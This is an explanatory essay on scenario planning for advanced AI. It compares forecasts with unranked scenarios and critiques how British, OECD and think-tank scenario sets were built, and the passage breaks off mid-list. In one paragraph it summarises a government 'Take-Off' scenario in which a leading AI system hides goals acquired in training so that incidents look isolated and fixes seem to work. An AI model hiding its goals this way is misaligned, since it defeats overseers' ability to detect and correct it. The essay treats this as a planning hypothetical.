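# Scenario planning for advanced AI risks and the use of unranked scenarios

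## What is a scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast?

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for a future that nobody can predict well. Planners write several accounts of how the world might develop, then check how a policy or an investment would fare in each. US military analysts were doing this in the 1950s, the oil company Shell took it up around 1970, and governments now do it for artificial intelligence (AI). The British government and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, both published AI scenarios in 2026 without saying how likely any of them was.

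One way to estimate how capable AI will be in 2030 is to ask people for forecasts. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed people from 20 April to 11 May. It asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. The median year was 2028 among superforecasters, who have unusually good records at prediction, and 2037 among the general public.

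*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, describes four scenarios. In "Progress Stalls", AI in 2030 can do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help. In "Progress Slows", it handles well-defined jobs that take hours or days, while people still review the important decisions. In "Progress Continues", AI does many professional computer tasks that would take a person a month. In "Progress Accelerates", AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and can revise its own strategic goals as circumstances change. The OECD team considers all four plausible and assigns them no probabilities.

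A government can use these two answers differently. Suppose a labour ministry is considering a retraining scheme for junior programmers. The scheme costs 100 million and would avert 300 million in losses if the eight-hour capability arrives by 2030 (these figures are invented). If the probability of that is 50%, the expected saving is 150 million, which is more than the scheme costs. If it is 20%, the expected saving is 60 million, which is less. The ministry needs a probability for this calculation, and the OECD's four scenarios don't provide one.

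The scenarios make the ministry examine the scheme itself. If the scheme teaches programmers to supervise AI systems, it looks sensible in the scenario where progress slows, since people still define the tasks and check the results. If progress stalls, the scheme is probably bigger than it needs to be. If progress accelerates, the supervising jobs may disappear along with the programming jobs, and the ministry will have retrained people for work that no longer exists. The forecast of eight-hour tasks would not have revealed that problem. The ministry might respond by choosing shorter courses or holding back some of the money.

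Forecasts can also be scored against what happens, which is harder to do with scenarios. The same panel of experts expected the longest task AI can complete at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, with the survey still running, the testing organisation METR added a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked a wider range of predictions against 18 months of progress and found most of them too slow, including his own. The OECD's scenarios can't be scored this way because almost any level of AI in 2030 will fall between the first and the fourth. Readers will therefore learn little from the outcome about whether the OECD chose its four scenarios well.

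### The main terms

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, written to test plans rather than to predict. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a stated or implied probability.

A work called a scenario can also be a forecast. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed narrative of AI development with two endings. They called it a scenario, but they also called it their best guess and named "predictive accuracy" as their goal. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work) to arrive, though their median estimates were somewhat later. By the definitions used here, *AI 2027* is a forecast in the form of a story, and it is fair to score it as a forecast.

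Calling a future "plausible" means judging it possible enough to be worth planning for, without giving it a probability. People can find a future plausible without expecting it. The specialists whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted mostly expected AI in 2030 to look like one of the two middle scenarios, yet all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. Planners often distinguish plausible futures from possible ones, which are a wider group, and probable ones, which are a narrower group. They also identify preferred futures, which are those somebody wants. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the British set, uses these categories and treats the likelihood of its own five scenarios as out of scope.

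The scenarios in a set differ on critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter greatly to the outcome and whose course is unknown. The British scenarios differ on six: AI capability, who controls and can access the models, security, adoption, job displacement and cooperation between countries. The OECD scenarios differ mainly on AI capability, which is one reason the two sets are hard to compare.

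### Risk and uncertainty

The usual justification for not giving probabilities goes back to the American economist Frank Knight, who separated risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Risk covers situations where people can work out the odds, either by reasoning from symmetry, as with dice, or by counting similar cases, as a fire insurer does with houses. Uncertainty covers situations too unusual to group with others, so there are no similar cases to count. Firms can insure against risk, and Knight argued that profit is what business owners earn for bearing uncertainty.

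Knight recognized that people facing a unique situation routinely estimate the odds and act on their estimates. He argued that these estimates, unlike an insurer's tables, aren't based on measurement. The main dispute about unranked scenarios is whether planners should write such estimates down anyway, and a section below covers it.

Deep uncertainty is a later and broader term for situations where decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the full range of outcomes. The Government Office for Science draws on the same idea, and adds that uncertainty, unlike risk, "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". That is too strong for AI, since METR's tests produce new data every time a leading model comes out, and forecasters change their minds in response. More data would help much less in predicting how rival states will behave once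 machines outperform their experts, because that has never happened. A question like "how will AI develop?" includes both kinds of uncertainty, and it helps to separate them before calling the whole question deeply uncertain.

### What could happen, and what someone wants to happen

The scenarios discussed so far are exploratory. They start from the present and describe what could happen. Normative scenarios start from a desired outcome and describe how to reach it. Planners call this backcasting when they work backward, step by step, from the goal to the present.

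The British and OECD scenarios are exploratory. The Government Office for Science left out any policy intervention by the UK government so that officials could add a policy and see what changed. Convergence Analysis, a research group working on catastrophic AI risk, uses the term "theories of victory" for normative AI scenarios, which describe how the world might avoid an existential catastrophe. It contrasts these with "threat models", which describe how such a catastrophe might happen. The group thinks theories of victory may be more useful for judging strategies, because it is easier to design a plan that reaches one outcome than a plan that avoids many.

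Confusing scenarios that describe possible futures with scenarios that set goals causes trouble. The British "Augmented Growth" scenario, with its economic boom and mostly secure AI systems, is one of five possible futures and comes with no explanation of how to bring it about, but a minister who reads it could easily mistake it for the government's target.

### Where the method came from

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force, took the word "scenario" from the film industry and gave it its modern use in planning. In the 1950s he was studying nuclear war between superpowers, for which there were no past cases to count. He wrote out hypothetical sequences of crises and decisions so that officials could see where a choice would matter. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener applied the approach to society at large, starting with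 a "surprise-free" projection and then writing variations on it. Kahn's scenarios did not depend on calculated probabilities, though a surprise-free projection does favor one future over the others.

The best-known case of scenario planning is Shell's. In the 1960s the company planned with a group-wide forecasting system. Pierre Wack, one of its planners, began experimenting with scenarios as an alternative. His first attempt, in 1971, combined the obvious uncertainties into several futures. By his own account it was of little use to managers, who learned only that things might go one way or another. So he turned to what was already settled (the "predetermined elements" discussed in a later section). Importing countries needed more oil every year, and several of the big producers couldn't spend the revenue they already had, so they had little reason to pump more. Wack concluded that oil prices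 would rise sharply, though he couldn't say when.

He then listed three things, which he called miracles, that would have to happen for the future most managers expected, with steady growth and cheap oil, to come true. Companies would have to find new reserves at an extraordinary rate, producing countries would have to run down their oil to suit their customers, and, with hardly any spare capacity, no war or accident could interrupt supply.

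In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, Arab oil producers cut output and embargoed the United States and some other countries. By January 1974 the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. As the story goes, Shell's managers had already thought through this possibility and reacted faster than their competitors.

The story comes largely from people who worked at Shell. Wack told it in two *Harvard Business Review* articles in 1985. Peter Schwartz, who made it famous in *The Art of the Long View* (1991), had run scenario planning at Shell after him. Michael Jefferson, who disputed parts of the accepted version in 2012, had once been the company's chief economist. Their accounts are good evidence of what Shell's planners did, but much weaker evidence that the scenarios improved the company's results, because nobody knows what Shell would have done without them.

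Shell is also an odd founding example for unranked scenarios. Wack put no probabilities on them, but he told managers that the official view needed three miracles, so they could tell he thought that future was unlikely.

In France a separate school developed, called *la prospective*. Gaston Berger, a philosopher and senior civil servant, founded a centre for it in Paris in 1957, and Bertrand de Jouvenel's Futuribles group followed a few years later. Both men thought a society partly chooses its future, so their work tended to be normative. In 1971 the French regional planning agency published a scenario of France in 2000 that extended current trends to a result the agency called unacceptable, to show what policy ought to prevent. Early *prospective* made little use of probabilities, but in the 1970s Michel Godet and others added formal methods that used experts' probabilities to compute a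 likelihood for each combination of events.

Those methods belong to a family called cross-impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer began developing in the United States in the mid-1960s. Analysts list possible events, ask experts how likely each one is, and then ask how the chances of each would change if another occurred. Suppose experts give 40% to a new ban on chip exports and 30% to a slowdown in AI training, and put the slowdown at 50% if the ban happens. Then:

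- ban and slowdown: 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%
- ban without slowdown: 40% − 20% = 20%
- slowdown without ban: 30% − 20% = 10%
- neither: 50%

Each line is a bare scenario with a probability attached. The experts can also use the arithmetic to find inconsistencies in their estimates. If they had put the probability of a slowdown given the ban at 80%, the first line would come to 32%. That is more than the 30% they gave for a slowdown under any circumstances, so they would have to revise their estimates. The drawback is that the method requires a lot of judgement, since ten events make 1,024 combinations.

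Probabilities have been part of scenario work for about sixty years, and leaving them out is one tradition among several. The AI scenario sets mostly follow Shell's approach. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios to inform decisions under deep uncertainty. The Centre for Future Generations, where they work, lists recent scenario projects by RAND and Shell among its models, along with the pathways that climate researchers use.

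### Why AI researchers took it up

Forecasters usually begin with a reference class, a group of similar past events, and ask how often the outcome occurred. No such group exists for the largest questions about AI. Convergence Analysis points out that there are no past arrivals of transformative AI from which to count how often humanity survived. It also cites older evidence that AI is hard to forecast. One analysis found that the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance in a 2019 tournament on AI progress, though another analysis, of a different set of questions, was more favorable. In a later tournament on existential risk, superforecasters and specialists debated for months without converging on AI.

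AI also changes quickly. According to the Government Office for Science, leading models could finish about half of software tasks that were roughly 4 minutes long in March 2024, and about half of those that were 12 hours long by February 2026. The office built its first AI scenarios in 2023 but did not publish them until April 2025. It replaced them with a new set 14 months later.

People who follow the subject closely also disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert thinks there is an 80% chance that most of its panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, expects it around 2050. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Some of the gap arises because these are different milestones, but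 much of it is real disagreement. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that records of actual work inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter tasks than such forecasts imply, and that this difference is growing.

Avin (2024) warns in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that such disagreement can paralyse an audience and that interested parties can exploit it. He thinks no existing tool reliably predicts how AI will develop, but that tools such as scenarios can reduce surprises and give people a common language for arguing about the futures they want. A ministry that can't decide whether Lifland or Naam is right can still prepare for both possibilities.

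This is a decent argument for scenarios, but a weaker one against forecasts than it may seem. The errors Todd found were mostly in the same direction, which a forecaster can correct for, and AI experts did better than the public. Scenarios also rely on experts. Hobbs and colleagues decided what was plausible partly by interviewing nine specialists, and the experts they consulted had low confidence in their own predictions.

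At least part of the disagreement between the two sides is factual, and Anthropic could help settle it by publishing its numbers. Lifland and colleagues moved their dates after METR estimated, in a report of 5 November 2026, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in earlier years. Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't released the kind of detail that OpenAI has.

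## How is a set of AI scenarios built?

Scenario writers have to choose which futures to describe, because a few uncertainties with several possible outcomes each can combine into thousands of futures, and a busy minister will read about five. Planners have three main ways to narrow them down. They can cross two uncertainties in a grid, combine many uncertainties and discard the inconsistent combinations, or start from a measured trend and describe how it could branch.

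### The two-by-two grid

The grid is the simplest method. Planners agree on a question and a date, list the forces that could affect the answer, and rank them by how much they matter and how uncertain they are. They take the top two forces, describe two opposite outcomes for each, and combine the outcomes in a grid of four boxes. Then they write a story for each box.

The Centre for Future Generations maps its AI scenarios by the pace of progress and the concentration of development. Someone building a grid from those two axes might fill it in like this:

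- gradual progress, few developers: a handful of companies sell steadily better products and have time to lock in their customers
- gradual progress, many developers: cheap models are everywhere and nobody is far ahead
- rapid progress, few developers: one or two organisations have systems that no one else can match
- rapid progress, many developers: dozens of groups hold very powerful systems, and no government can keep track of them all

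Four boxes are easy to remember, and the planners don't have to discard any of them. But the scenarios depend on which two uncertainties the planners choose as axes. The British government's 2026 set has six critical uncertainties, which can be paired to make 15 different grids. Planners who pick pace and concentration leave out whether developers can control their systems. They still have to address control in each story, so they assume one answer per box and readers never see the alternative. In the box with rapid progress and few developers, the systems might or might not do what their developers want, and a government's whole plan could depend on whether they do.

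The axes should also be reasonably independent. If every new generation of AI costs far more than the last, rapid progress will tend to drive out smaller developers, so a scenario with both rapid progress and many developers needs an explanation. Looking for one is usually more useful than dropping the scenario, because it may reveal a possibility worth planning for, such as thieves stealing a leading model and spreading copies.

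The Centre wanted more than two dimensions, so it built its scenarios with morphological analysis, which Norwegian security planners had already used successfully. The first British AI scenarios came out during this work, and the Centre took their use of the same method as a sign that it had chosen well.

### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis means listing the possible states of each uncertainty, combining them, and removing combinations judged inconsistent. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the report on the first British set, clearly describes how this was done in practice. More than 70 experts contributed through workshops and reviews.

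The office started with 27 small uncertainties, such as whether AI can improve itself and how much countries rely on global supply chains. It grouped them into five big ones: capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and geopolitics. For each big uncertainty, it wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. The outcomes for capability range from AI that responds only when called on, with a person overseeing it, to an early form of AGI that sets its own goals and improves itself. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

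The office then compared each outcome with every outcome on the other axes. This gave 40 pairs, because five axes make ten pairs of axes, each with four pairings of outcomes. If the office judged a pair incoherent, it could strike out the 8 of the 32 combinations that contained it, one for each way of setting the other three axes. These checks left 13 combinations. Experts voted on them, and the office chose five that it considered diverse and interesting enough.

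The vote chose among combinations that had already passed the consistency checks, and left out eight of the 13. Diversity depends on the whole set, so five individually popular scenarios can still leave some possible futures uncovered.

The office made some judgements even earlier, when it wrote the extremes. The high end of "use" had AI embedded in daily life and a public that felt good about it, while the low end had little use and an unhappy public, so the axis left out heavy use of AI by people who resent it. The office called its axes "unrealistically binary" and put detail back when it wrote the stories. This helped with the gap, because in "AI Disrupts the Workforce" companies across the economy deploy AI and there is a strong public backlash.

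For the 2026 set, the Government Office for Science used six axes and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all of them:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
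| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score can describe a bad outcome, such as a 5 for labour displacement, which means AI is replacing large numbers of workers. The scores are also relative to what is plausible for 2030, so a 1 for capability still means AI much better than today's, and a 5 for security still allows some criminal use.

Six axes with five levels each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, of which the set contains five. Comparing outcomes in pairs takes less work, because there are only 375 pairs, which a patient group of people could get through. In the first British set, there were more pairs than combinations, so comparing pairs saved no work. Three outcomes can also clash even when every two of them fit together, and a check on pairs will miss this.

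The table also shows what the set leaves out. Every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5. The office generally assumes that better AI will be used more widely because it will be more reliable and people will trust it. It concedes that adoption of very capable AI could be low if few people have access to it, or if laws, habits and organisations hinder its use. A department that wants to test its plans against very capable AI with low adoption will have to write that scenario itself.

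### How a consistency check can remove the dangerous case

A smaller example shows how much can go wrong at this step. Suppose three uncertainties have two outcomes each: capability grows slowly or fast, security is weak or strong, and adoption is low or high. That gives eight combinations. The planners agree to rule out fast progress with low adoption, since companies will want to use such capable systems. They also rule out weak security with high adoption, since people won't rely on systems they can't trust.

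| Capability | Security | Adoption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | weak | low | stays |
| slow | weak | high | out: weak security with high adoption |
| slow | strong | low | stays |
| slow | strong | high | stays |
| fast | weak | low | out: fast with low adoption |
| fast | weak | high | out: weak security with high adoption |
| fast | strong | low | out: fast with low adoption |
| fast | strong | high | stays |

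The two rules leave four combinations and exclude the most dangerous one, which has fast progress, weak security and high adoption. Fast progress now appears only with strong security. Neither rule links progress to security directly, but together they do, because fast progress requires high adoption and high adoption requires strong security. An official who tested a safety policy on this set would conclude that security needs no attention whenever AI improves quickly, though nobody in the room argued for that.

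The British "Take-Off" scenario has the missing pattern, with capability at 5, security at 1 and adoption at 4. The office's story explains how the three can occur together. The United States and China are in an arms race, so people dismiss safety concerns and rush to use the systems. The leading AI system picked up goals during training and hides them well enough that each incident looks isolated and each fix seems to work. People rely on insecure AI because they fear falling behind and don't know how insecure it is.

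The rule against combining weak security with high adoption rests on the claim that people don't usually rely on insecure technology, which is a judgement of likelihood, not logic. A planner who removes a combination for that reason treats its probability as zero or negligible, even though the set is supposed to have no probabilities.

Planners can test whether two outcomes really contradict each other by asking whether anyone can tell a believable story in which both happen, as the office did for "Take-Off". If someone can, the combination is at worst unlikely, and planners who drop it should give that as the reason. No such story is possible for a real contradiction, such as AI doing all of a country's office work while people do most of it.

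### The rules that one team published

The first British report gives the number of combinations that survived, but its methodology chapter doesn't list the pairs the office rejected. The Centre for Future Generations published rules, so readers can see the kind of reasoning behind them.

The Centre began with 25 parameters and cut them to nine. It wanted parameters that would change major decisions, such as where billions in investment go, and that were as independent of each other as possible. It set aside causes too far upstream, such as a global economic crisis, and results too far downstream, such as job losses. Convergence Analysis similarly chooses what it calls strategic parameters, which are features of the world that strongly affect which strategy would work, such as how soon transformative AI arrives. It then combines their possible values to produce scenarios. This approach keeps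 planners from spending time on differences that would leave every decision unchanged, but they risk having to know which decisions matter before they have explored the futures.

Each of the Centre's nine parameters is a yes-or-no question, usually with a threshold. The answer for automated AI research is yes if AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times as fast. The answer for powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is yes if at least one such model took more than 10²⁷ computing operations to train. These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but people can argue about them and later check whether they have been crossed. Nine such questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers.

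The Centre discarded combinations that it found "inconsistent, implausible, or irrelevant", and its rules include all of these.

One rule follows almost entirely from the Centre's definitions. The Centre defines a clear front-runner as a developer at least a year ahead of all competitors, and a narrow American lead as one of less than a year over China. An American company can't be a year ahead of everyone while America is less than a year ahead of China, so the Centre excluded the combination unless an international agreement is coordinating development. (The Centre's explanation of the rule contradicts its own definition by describing the narrow lead as at least a year, but the rule only makes sense with the definition.) Even this rule has an exception, because the front-runner could be Chinese.

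Another rule rests on a forecast. The Centre excluded an escalating AI race between the American and Chinese governments unless AI can already speed up AI research, because it thought governments would probably not make AI a top security priority before then. But a government could start spending tens of billions earlier because it fears that its rival will reach that point first.

The Centre also chose scenarios for their relevance to policy. It left out futures where powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. The Centre is open about this choice, which keeps the set small but makes it less useful for deciding whether to restrict open-weight models. In a set built this way, every scenario with powerful open-weight models also includes large-scale misuse and so favours restriction, which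 prevents a fair test of the benefits of leaving them unrestricted.

The last rule is also about relevance. The Centre reasoned that AI is less likely to be very capable if it hasn't automated AI research, so it matters less whether anyone has solved alignment (found a reliable way to make AI share its developer's goals). The Centre therefore dropped scenarios with neither automated research nor a solution to alignment. Taken literally, this means alignment is solved in every remaining scenario without automated research, which can't be what the Centre intended. The Centre would have done better to merge the two cases and leave open whether alignment is solved.

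These four rules cut the number of possible combinations from 512 to 210. Automated research, alignment and rivalry could combine in 8 ways, and the rules leave 5. They also leave 3 of the 4 combinations of open-weight models and guardrails against misuse, and 7 of the 8 combinations of the front-runner, the American lead and the agreement. No rule restricts the ninth parameter, useful AI agents, so both of its values remain. Multiplying these gives 5 × 3 × 7 × 2 = 210.

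The Centre then grouped similar combinations by hand into ten storylines and sent drafts to about 20 experts, who identified at least one future that the Centre's assumptions had excluded. The Centre had assumed that a state-backed AI race would end in acute conflict. Some experts thought the rivals might act more cautiously and settle into a long standoff, so the Centre wrote both endings. Outside readers are good at noticing such omissions, and consulting them is probably a stronger safeguard than refining the rules.

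Planners also choose scenarios for reasons unrelated to how the world works. The Government Office for Science deliberately left largely favourable futures out of its first set, though its 2026 set includes a rosier one. For the first set, it had assumed no new action by the British government, and most of the experts it consulted thought good outcomes would need some. It also wanted scenarios that would make officials uncomfortable. Both reasons make sense for testing policy, but they mean that the five troubling scenarios reflect the office's selection rule, and that the share of scenarios in a set that end badly doesn't estimate how likely bad outcomes are.

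### Branching from a measured trend

The OECD's scenarios differ mainly in how capable AI becomes, which allows a simpler method. In its basic form, planners take a measurement that has been growing steadily and ask what happens if the growth stops, slows, continues or speeds up.

Suppose AI can now complete tasks that take a person one hour, and this length has been doubling every six months (these numbers are invented). Four years from now, the branches would look like this:

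- growth stops: 1 hour
- growth slows to one doubling a year: 16 hours
- growth continues: 256 hours, or more than six working weeks
- growth speeds up to a doubling every four months: 4,096 hours, or about two working years

The planners don't have to sort through combinations or argue over consistency rules, but they do have to choose the growth rates, and a modest change in the rate greatly changes the result. If they chose a doubling every five months for the fast branch, they would get about 775 hours, less than a fifth as much.

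Hobbs and colleagues used calculations of this kind to make their scenarios more concrete. A later section covers the formulas. To build the scenarios, they also reviewed research on AI, mapped the forces driving it, and interviewed experts. They call "Progress Stalls", "Progress Slows", "Progress Continues" and "Progress Accelerates" scenario classes because each covers a wide range of more detailed futures.

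Nine indicators describe what AI can do in each class. The OECD developed them with AI researchers and psychologists. Each runs from 1 to 5, where 5 means roughly human-level ability.

| Indicator | Late 2024 and Progress Stalls | Progress Slows | Progress Continues | Progress Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
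| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Metacognition here means a system's ability to monitor its own reasoning and judge how sure it should be. Robotic intelligence means the ability to act independently in the physical world, which takes more than handling objects.

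The OECD tied the scale to human abilities partly because those abilities change very little, so the scale should stay useful as AI improves. This works until AI passes the top of the scale. The team could only rate superintelligence "greater than 5" on seven of the indicators, which doesn't distinguish a system slightly better than people from one that is much better.

Nine indicators with five levels each could make almost two million profiles. The team narrowed these to four classes by assuming that the different abilities would keep improving at roughly their current rates relative to one another. If language is ahead of robotics today, it stays ahead or level in every class. This assumption rules out combinations, as consistency checks do in morphological analysis, and it deserves the same suspicion, because a breakthrough could put robotics ahead of language without any logical contradiction.

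Hobbs and colleagues recognised this and added eight variants, two for each class:

- Progress Stalls: AI gets better at narrow problems such as coding, or becomes a simple agent that can run errands on a computer.
- Progress Slows: robots improve more than expected, or AI remains poor at dealing with people.
- Progress Continues: AI has a bad memory, or it is of little use outside the digital world.
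- Progress Accelerates: AI reaches human level on all nine indicators, including the physical ones, or it becomes superintelligent.

The variants let a planner consider one ability at a time, although abilities don't always vary independently. In the variant with a poor memory, the team also lowered the scores for social interaction and problem solving, since it is hard to work with people or solve a complicated problem while forgetting the context. Changing only the memory score would have described a system that probably couldn't exist.

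The method is weaker at showing how AI develops between now and 2030. The OECD team points out that AI could improve rapidly until 2027 and then level off. By 2030 it might look much like AI that had improved slowly all along. The difference matters to a labour ministry, because the fast path brings most of the disruption within a year or so, while the slow one gives the ministry four years to adjust. The Centre for Future Generations wrote its stories year by year for this reason.

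### What the experts contribute

Even when one trend has only four branches, someone has to decide that all four are worth including. Hobbs and colleagues gave reasons for and against each branch, along with a historical parallel for each. Passenger aircraft became much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots, as AI might if progress stalls. The discovery of antibiotics slowed after the 1960s, once researchers had found the easy ones. Computer chips improved at a steady rate for five decades, and the cost of reading DNA fell faster and faster after 2000. These parallels show that all four patterns occur, but not which one AI will follow, and a parallel for almost any curve is easy to find in the history of technology.

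The reasons for and against are more useful, because readers can check whether they still hold. One reason to expect a stall was that there were signs that simply making models bigger was bringing smaller gains than developers had hoped. One reason to doubt it was that even disappointing gains would probably add up to some improvement by 2030. The team kept a class if the evidence was too weak to discount it. This is an easy test to pass, and the British office applied a harder one by looking for combinations to eliminate.

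The team chose its nine interviewees for their knowledge of computer science or robotics. It asked them to forecast AI's peak performance by 2030, what AI would still be unable to do, and whether different abilities would improve together. The experts generally expected quick progress in mathematics, programming and work on a computer, and slower progress in robotics. The scores follow the same pattern, with the two physical indicators lowest or tied for lowest in every main class. The experts' views about what was likely therefore helped shape a set of scenarios without probabilities. It's hard to see how else to build one, but the result depends on whom the team asked. Given the panel's expertise, it isn't surprising that a public backlash or a fall in investment appears in the OECD scenarios mainly as a reason for AI to improve more slowly. In the British set, public hostility also affects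 who uses AI and for what.

An OECD expert group then reviewed the draft, which gave a wider range of people the chance to object. But the field is small, and some people contribute to several projects. Centre for Future Generations staff thanked Hobbs and his co-author Dexter Docherty for contributing to their scenarios, and the Centre's expert group included Kokotajlo and Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*. One of the nine people the OECD team interviewed works at the UK's AI Security Institute, which helped the British office with its 2026 set. All three sets include a future where AI progress slows or stalls and another where it accelerates uncontrollably, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the teams had worked separately.

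## What do all the scenarios hold fixed, and can it be relied on?

A department that tests a plan against five scenarios learns how the plan performs under the conditions that differ between them, but not whether it depends on a condition they all share. For example, if robots are clumsy in all five scenarios, a plan that depends on clumsy robots will pass every test.

Planners hold things fixed across scenarios for three reasons. A predetermined element is a development they think is already settled because its causes have occurred. A framing assumption is a condition they fix to keep the exercise manageable, whether or not they expect it to hold. A foundational commitment is a goal, duty or principle they mean to keep whatever happens. All three look alike to a reader because each holds in every scenario, but they fail in different ways.

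### Rain that has already fallen

Wack used the Ganges to explain predetermined elements. Once heavy monsoon rain has fallen in the upper basin, people who know the river can tell without a weather forecast that a flood will reach Rishikesh within about two days, and Allahabad and Benares some days later.

AI has a few good equivalents. Developers have released many open-weight models, and people all over the world have copies, so those models will still be around in 2030 whatever governments decide about future releases. The Government Office for Science similarly treats wide use of AI as a given. Even its lowest adoption score describes widespread use, because so many people already use AI. ChatGPT alone grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025. Wide use is a weaker example than the copied models, since people can stop using a product.

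The office also lists findings that recur across most or all of its scenarios, including that AI "capabilities will continue to increase". The scenarios can't support this finding, because the office assumed it when it set the bottom of its capability scale well above today's AI. Hobbs and colleagues thought a plateau was plausible. The British office had about eight more months of evidence than they did, and it may well be right. But its finding is still a forecast, because further progress depends on future investment, chips and discoveries.

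A planner who calls an outcome predetermined should be able to name the cause that has already occurred and each step from that cause to the outcome, because something could interrupt those steps. For example, even after rain has fallen upstream on the Ganges, a dam could stop the flood from reaching a city downstream.

### Assumptions that keep the exercise manageable

The office's exclusion of British policy is a sensible framing assumption, though nobody expects the British government to do nothing about AI until 2030. Readers could mistake it for a prediction, which would make them too gloomy about Britain's prospects, or for a recommendation that the government leave AI alone.

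The assumption also limits what can happen in the stories. In "Slow Burn", populist parties campaign against AI, and some organisations avoid using it. Those parties can't win a British election and ban AI from hospitals, because that would be a British policy. The office acknowledges that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, especially if it leads governments to intervene. In "Augmented Growth", allied countries agree on shared safety standards, but it is hard to see how Britain could join them without adopting a policy.

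The OECD also keeps the relative pace of progress in different abilities on trend as a framing assumption, and the British scenarios make a similar one. In both "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off", the office expects the automation of physical work to keep lagging behind that of cognitive work after 2030. A labour ministry that treated this as a predetermined element might retrain programmers as builders and carers. It could test that plan against all nine main scenarios in the two sets without considering a future in which robots catch up. The OECD variant with better robots would test the plan more usefully.

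*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, states the assumptions it holds fixed, and it depends on them as a scenario set would. It assumes that developers will keep building AI in roughly the current way, that AI won't stop improving at human level, and that nobody knows when very capable systems will arrive. It also assumes that AI may speed up its own development, and that there will be no large jumps in capability while computing power and research effort grow smoothly.

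The assumption that AI will not advance in sudden jumps matters most to the plan. The team intends to find flaws in its safety methods by testing them on each generation of AI. This works only if the next generation resembles the last, so a reader who expects a sudden jump has reason to distrust this part of the plan. The assumption still allows rapid change, because computing power and research effort could grow very quickly.

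### How the health department used the British set

The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 British scenarios to test its own strategies. It kept the office's framework but treated high AI capability as a baseline, because it reasoned that advanced AI will exist and the open question is how Britain deploys and governs it. It therefore took the three scenarios with advanced AI, "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off", and extended them further into the future. It also reinterpreted the other uncertainties for health. Global cooperation, for example, came to include whether Britain builds its own AI or buys it. The department interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others to check whether the scenarios were credible and complete.

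This made the set more relevant, and it is reasonable to spend most of the time on futures that would strain the health system. But by dropping "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", the department excluded more than slow progress.

"Slow Burn" is the scenario in which public opposition discourages some uses of AI in healthcare. "Open Frontier" is the only one with a top score for distribution and access, meaning that many developers compete and open-weight models rival the best private ones. The department wanted to know whether adopting AI would lock it in to a supplier's platform. That risk is probably lowest in "Open Frontier", where it could switch to a cheap alternative. Adoption is also high in all three remaining scenarios, although the department still counted it as an uncertainty.

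The department also overstated how certain high capability was. In the scenarios it kept, AI at least matches most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030. If AI falls short of that, a hospital that stopped training radiologists will be in serious trouble, whereas merely preparing for such AI would only have wasted some money. The department could have kept its baseline and still tested its riskiest decisions against "Slow Burn".

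### Finding the assumptions a plan depends on

James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND developed a method for this problem, called assumption-based planning, for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. It starts from a plan that already exists. Planners list the assumptions behind the plan and look for those that are "load-bearing", meaning that the plan would have to change substantially if they were false. They then ask which of these could plausibly fail during the plan's lifetime. For each vulnerable assumption they add three things:

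- a signpost, which is something observable that would show the assumption is failing (a later section covers how to choose these)
- a shaping action, which makes the assumption more likely to hold
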